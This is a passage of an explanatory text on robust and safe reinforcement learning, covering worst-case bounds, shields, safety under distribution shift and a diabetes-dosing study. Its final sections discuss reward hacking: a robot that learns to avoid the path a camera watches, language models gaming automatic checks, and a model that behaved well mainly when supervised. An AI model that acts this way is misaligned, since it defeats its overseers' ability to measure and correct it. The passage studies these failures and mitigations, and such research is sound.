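Each of several training environments provides its own lower bound on the return. Suppose the new site's chance of a fall is within 0.1 of the chances at both a dry site and a damp one. The dry site guarantees a return of 8.8 for the short path, and the damp site guarantees 8. The average, 8.4, is a valid bound, but so is 8.8. Zhang and colleagues compared an algorithm that averages the bounds with one that takes the largest at each step, both of which they developed. They tested them on a game about crossing a frozen lake, with training environments at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3 from the test environment. Taking the largest bound worked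 better because it prevented the distant environment from making the policy too cautious.

In the can-collecting task, both algorithms learned to wait instead of searching, and they outperformed the non-pessimistic methods by about 195% in the test environment. This test favours caution, because the success rate of searches fell from about 0.9 to 0.1 and the uncertainty set's radius of 0.8 was just large enough to cover the drop. If searches had still succeeded 90% of the time, the same policy would have waited and lost the reward from searching. Zhang and colleagues accept that domain randomisation can do better when the operator's knowledge of the distance is inaccurate. An operator with no such knowledge can use a set that contains every possible environment, but then the short path's guaranteed return is 0.

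### Disturbances that were missing from training

Guarantees of this kind say nothing about environments outside the set, so only tests can show how robust policies behave there. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, provide a benchmark with more than sixty tasks for such tests. The tasks include walking, manipulating objects with a robot hand, finding a way through mazes, moving under safety constraints and coordinating several agents. The benchmark can disturb three parts of a task:

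- what the agent observes, including its reward;
- the action it carries out;
- the environment, including the robot's own body and its surroundings.

The disturbances can be random noise, deliberate attacks, changes to the robot's dynamics or changes to its surroundings. They can occur at every step or only occasionally, and either in both training and testing or in testing alone.

The best check on generalisation is to test the agent with a disturbance it didn't face in training. Gu and colleagues did this with standard RL on HalfCheetah by adding random noise to the agent's observations or actions. Performance dropped faster when the noise appeared only in testing. In another experiment, false observations chosen by a language model reduced the performance of a four-legged robot trained with PPO more than random noise did.

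The main experiments exposed the robust methods to the disturbances during training as well as testing. Even so, the OMPO method did much worse when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's torso and foot changed length, than under stable conditions. On tasks where the position of a door or the colour and position of an object changed, the RSC method was more stable than two others, ATLA and DBC. These results show that robust methods struggle even with disturbances they were trained on, but not which method would perform best under new ones.

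The claim that adversarial training prepares an agent for unforeseen conditions is still common. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), for example, claims that the resulting policies generalise better to disturbances outside the training distribution. The best support comes from early experiments. Pinto and colleagues kept mass and friction fixed in training, but their agents still coped with changes in both. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper with varied friction, joint damping and inertia but a fixed torso mass. The hopper handled a broad range of new masses, though a narrower range than one trained with varied masses.

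The benefit seems to depend on the practised disturbance physically resembling the new one. For example, pushing a hopper alters the forces on it, and so does changing its mass or friction. Similarly, in Queeney and Benosman's experiments, training on varied simulators helped much more when the simulators differed in the right parameter.

### When the two goals agree

Training for robustness most easily improves generalisation when the same behaviour works in many environments. A hopper that keeps its balance under strong pushes can use the same skill with a heavier torso. The delivery robot's best path, however, depends on the floor. If the robot can't see the floor, it has to choose between doing well at wet sites and doing well elsewhere.

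If the robot can see the floor without losing any return, the conflict disappears, because taking the best path at each site gives both the highest average return and the highest worst-case return. But always taking the long path gives the same worst-case return, so worst-case training gives the robot no reason to learn to use the short path at dry sites. Giving the average return even a small weight, much as Xu and Mannor do, breaks the tie in favour of taking the best path at each site.

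An agent that can't see its environment may still learn about it. Rajeswaran and colleagues started a hopper with a badly wrong distribution over mass and friction, ran its cautious policy in the test environment, and updated the distribution with Bayes' rule after each episode. After five episodes it could hop without falling, and after 11 it had a good policy. They estimate that a standard algorithm starting from scratch would need more than 20,000 episodes. Starting cautiously worked here because every hop gave evidence about mass and friction, whereas the delivery robot gets no evidence about the smooth floor while it takes the long path.

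## Does safe behaviour carry over to new environments?

If the delivery robot always takes the long path, it never learns about smooth floors. This does no harm until it moves to a site without a long path. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call exploration and safety conflicting concepts, because an agent has to try things to learn about them and some of those things are dangerous. Generalisation makes the conflict worse, since experience that an agent doesn't need in training may be necessary in a new environment.

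### Experience that training doesn't require

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed this on a 5 by 5 grid. In training, the agent starts in one corner and must reach the corner four moves away along the same edge. Reaching it earns 2 and every other move loses 0.04, so the best possible return is 1.88. The test changes only the starting square, which is now the corner diagonally opposite the goal, and the best possible return from there is 1.72.

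Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated future rewards $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each square. One version usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes takes a random one. The other takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that square, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, both versions quickly learned the best training route. From the new corner, the version with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the other did much worse and its results varied widely. The best training route crosses only five of the 25 squares, so an agent can be perfect in training and know little about the rest of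 the grid.

Jiang and colleagues then built a deep RL method, EDE, that trains several value estimates and explores where they disagree. On new Procgen levels, its median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier method of the same type. In Crafter, a game that generates a new world for every episode, changing only how an existing algorithm explores raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%.

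More exploration wasn't always better. Two methods that explored wherever outcomes were uncertain, even if only because of chance, did worse on Procgen than the basic algorithm they modified. This matters for safety because a robot that has already measured the risk of falling at a wet site learns little from falling there again.

These experiments put no limit on harm. A safety rule that protects the agent in training can leave it unprepared for the test. If a rule had closed the far edge of the grid during training, for example, the agent would have begun the test in a square it had never visited, with no estimates to guide it.

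The grid is an easy case, because the agent could have visited the new starting square in training. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) ask whether extra exploration also helps in contexts that the agent could never have reached. In their example, an agent has to move to the centre of a cross. It trains in four contexts, each with its own background colour and starting point. Along the best routes, the colour alone determines the right move, so a standard agent learns to follow the colour and fails when the background is white. An agent that has visited every arm of the cross in every colour can't rely on this shortcut and does much better on white.

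Weltevrede and colleagues' method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps that ignore reward. The agent then treats its current state as a new starting point and learns only from what happens afterwards. They trained agents on 200 layouts of four connected rooms and tested them on 200 others that were unreachable in training. Explore-Go did better on the new layouts than a version of EDE's continuous exploration, even though that version covered more of the training layouts. The difference seems to come from how accurately the agents estimate the value of states. An agent that explores constantly visits many states but seldom follows its own policy from them, so its estimates are poor.

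This is moderately good news for safe learning, since an agent may not need to try everything to generalise well. But Explore-Go discards the data from its exploratory steps, and on a real floor those steps could be the most dangerous part of training. If a designer kept them within safe areas, the agent would practise only from safe starting points and might not learn to recover from a slip.

### What simulators and adaptive shields assume

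A fall in a simulator hurts nobody, so the agent can explore freely there. What it learns is only as good as the simulator. As and colleagues, who developed SPiDR, prove a bound on how much the harm can grow in reality. If $P^*$ is the real transition function and $P_c$ is the one in a simulator with parameters $c$, then

$$J_C(\pi,P^*)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_c\big[J_C(\pi,P_c)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D(P_c,P^*)(s,a)\big].$$

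$D$ is the distance between the simulated and real predictions of the next state, averaged over the states reached by the policy in the simulator. $L$ measures how sharply the real future cost changes between neighbouring states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction in front equals $99L$, so an average prediction error of only 0.01 can add almost $L$ to the total cost. As and colleagues point out that estimating either $L$ or $D$ requires data from the real system. Exploring in the simulator is safe, but the designer has to assume how large the simulator's errors are.

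Without a good simulator, the agent has to learn in the real environment, where a shield can limit the risk. The robust shields described earlier use data collected in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the shield while the agent learns. By default, its algorithm repeats four steps.

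1. The agent acts for 1,000 episodes, and the algorithm counts how often each action leads to each next state.
2. The algorithm turns these counts into an interval for each transition probability.
3. It computes a new shield from the worst probabilities in the intervals. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.
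4. The agent continues to learn under the new shield.

As with the earlier shields, more data make the shield less strict. But the data are hard to get, because the shield treats an untried action much like one known to be dangerous. With a 5% limit, it would block the delivery robot's short path even at a dry site, so the robot would collect no evidence that the path is safe.

Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by making 5% of actions random and letting these bypass the shield. The delivery robot would then take the short path on 2.5% of trips and fall on fewer than 1% of trips, even at a wet site. In a 100-step task, however, the agent makes about five random moves per episode, any of which the shield might have blocked. When the researchers restricted random moves to those the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

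A shield that allows mixtures of actions can avoid this deadlock. Even if the robot knew nothing about the floor and every short trip might end in a fall, it could take the short path on 5% of trips without exceeding the limit, and slowly learn from them.

In one of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, the agent earns more by visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well, but it may be dragged in. The results show how much safety and reward depend on what the shield knows and how often it changes:

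| Shield in the gravity environment | Final reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, new shield every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0% |
| Adaptive, new shield every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Adaptive, new shield every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

With updates every 1,000 episodes, the adaptive shield was about as safe as one with perfect information, but the agent received less than half as much reward. The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, and follows it for 100 steps. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent chose the risky road and 40% of episodes were unsafe. When it looked at least 100 steps ahead, the agent chose the safe road.

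The method assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible and that their probabilities don't change. The second assumption seriously limits generalisation. In the earlier trial, the robot fell 20 times in 1,000 short trips at a dry site, which was enough data for a shield to allow the short path on every trip. If the robot then moves to a wet site and keeps adding to the same counts, it will make about 65 short trips and fall about 20 times before the top of the interval passes 5%. The shield reacts slowly because its estimate still includes the 1,000 trips that made it accurate at the dry site. The operator could reset the counts at each new site, but the robot would then lose everything it had learned.

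### How reward and safety change in new environments

After training, the agent has to stay within the limit in places where nobody has tested it, and its average reward can be a poor guide to whether it does. If the robot learned at a damp site to choose its path by tossing a coin, it may keep doing so at new sites where the chance of a fall on the short path is spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15. Its reward would still average 8.5, but it would break the 5% limit at half of those sites.

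In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight safe RL algorithms on simulated people with diabetes. Each algorithm trained an agent to recommend insulin doses and meals. For each age group and type of treatment, the agent trained on a single patient in one-day episodes. They then tested it without further training for seven simulated days on patients whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food.

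They measured the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which tracks the reward, and a risk index, which tracks the cost. The risk index penalises low readings more heavily than high ones. By its formula, a reading of 50 is about as risky as one of 250, although the first is only 20 below the target range and the second is 70 above it. These are the results for six of the algorithms:

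| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

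Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average with the training patient but missed both with new patients. The eighth, PCPO, had almost no generalisation gap because it performed badly with all patients.

The study is good evidence that meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it elsewhere, but it doesn't show that safety generalises worse than reward. For the seven better algorithms, the risk index rose by 36% to 80%, while time in range fell by 10% to 14% of its original value. This comparison depends on whether we measure time inside or outside the range. Time outside the range rose by 49% to 110%, which is at least as large as the rise in the risk index.

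In real-robot tests by As and colleagues, only SPiDR stayed within the safety limit. On the four-legged robot, reward fell by about the same amount for SPiDR and for ordinary domain randomisation when the policies moved from simulation to reality, so an operator couldn't have told from the rewards which policy was safe. Success under one set of altered conditions also appears to be weak evidence of success under another. RAMU, with its default settings, followed commands in only about 12% of trials on this robot and fell in the rest, although it had performed about as well as SPiDR on a set of standard simulated tasks.

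The kind of novelty matters too. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes new values within a familiar range from new structures. The researchers regard the first as easier, and test it by holding back some target speeds from the training range. To test the second, they train agents with goals and obstacles near the centre, then give them tasks outside that pattern. They also report that training with varied cost targets lets the agent follow a chosen safety budget in the new layouts, so an agent can learn to respect limits in general instead of one fixed limit.

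Another remedy leaves the policy unchanged and checks its actions during deployment. Kwon and colleagues add a shield that forecasts a patient's glucose for each of the policy's most likely recommendations and lowers the probability of those with a dangerous forecast. The forecasting model combines several learned patterns of glucose change, weighted to fit the patient's recent data. In simulated patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range from about 79% to 93% and lowered its risk index from about 5.1 to 2.7.

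The shield couldn't fix a bad policy, because it only adjusts the policy's action probabilities. PCPO's time in range stayed below 46% in every group. For patients without a pump, the shield increased PPO-Lagrangian's time in range but also made glucose levels more variable.

Kwon and colleagues prove that an action the shield accepts keeps glucose above 70 with a chosen probability, as long as the forecast has at least that probability of being no more than 10 too high. But the shield doesn't fully block the actions it rejects. The researchers also switch its forecasts off when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused repeated overcorrections, so the proof doesn't cover the range in which low glucose begins. They acknowledge that events such as unannounced meals could invalidate the forecasts.

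The diabetes shield makes the policy safer because its model of harm adapts to new patients. The delivery robot shows why this matters more than generalisation in the ordinary sense. Suppose it works at dry, damp and wet sites in equal numbers, with a limit of 5% falls at every site:

| What the robot can do at a new site | Average return | Falls at dry sites | Falls at damp sites | Falls at wet sites |
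|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeat the coin toss it learned at a damp site | 8.30 | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Predict which path earns more | 8.93 | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Predict earnings and falls, and apply the limit | 8.77 | 2% | 5% | 0% |

Learning to predict earnings has the same effect as the free floor sensor. The robot falls less often on average but breaks the limit at damp sites. Better generalisation keeps the robot within the limit at every site only when the robot predicts falls accurately and acts on those predictions.

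### When the unsafe behaviour generalises

The robot in the last row of the table still depends on an accurate record of its falls. If the record is wrong, better generalisation can make the problem harder to detect. The damp site, for example, has two short paths and a camera that covers only one of them. In training, the camera always covers the path on the right, so a robot with a limit on recorded falls learns to use the path on the left. At new sites, the camera is equally likely to cover either path.

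A robot that has learned "go left" and one that has learned "use the path without a camera" both fall on 10% of trips at every site. The operator sees the first robot's falls at half of the new sites, but never sees the second robot's. The second robot has generalised better, because it has learned to exploit an error in the record of harm wherever that error occurs. Unlike the training reward in goal misgeneralisation, this record was wrong from the start.

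Language models may be especially prone to this kind of generalisation. Developers often train them with RL to satisfy a single score or an automatic pass-or-fail check, which captures only part of what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the resulting failures are no longer isolated bugs, because these models work on open-ended tasks and can reason about how they are being evaluated. A model that learns to satisfy the check instead of doing the task could do the same on any task with an imperfect check. A model in Çağatan and Zhao's experiment learned something similar, but only within one small game, where it probably avoided a punished tile mainly when a supervisor was present.

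One response is to restrict what the model can learn. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) observes that much of the improvement from RL comes from changing a model's parameters in one main direction, which stays fairly steady throughout training. It argues that reward hacking begins when training drifts into other directions that raise the measured reward but don't improve true performance. The proposed method keeps each update within trusted directions taken from a clean reference.

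This substantially delayed reward hacking. The delay is useful if developers stop training in time, but they still need a way to recognise when hacking has begun. The method also depends on a clean reference, which presumably requires some training with a correct reward. It addresses how a model learns to exploit its reward, so a model that has already learned to do so needs a different remedy.

Correcting the measurement would deal with the cause. The operator could point the camera at one of the two short paths at random on each trip, without the robot knowing which. The camera would then record half of the falls on each path, so a limit of 2.5% on recorded falls would enforce a limit of 5% on all falls. The robot would gain nothing by choosing one short path over the other, and the rule it learned would keep it within the limit at any new site where it could predict the chance of a fall.
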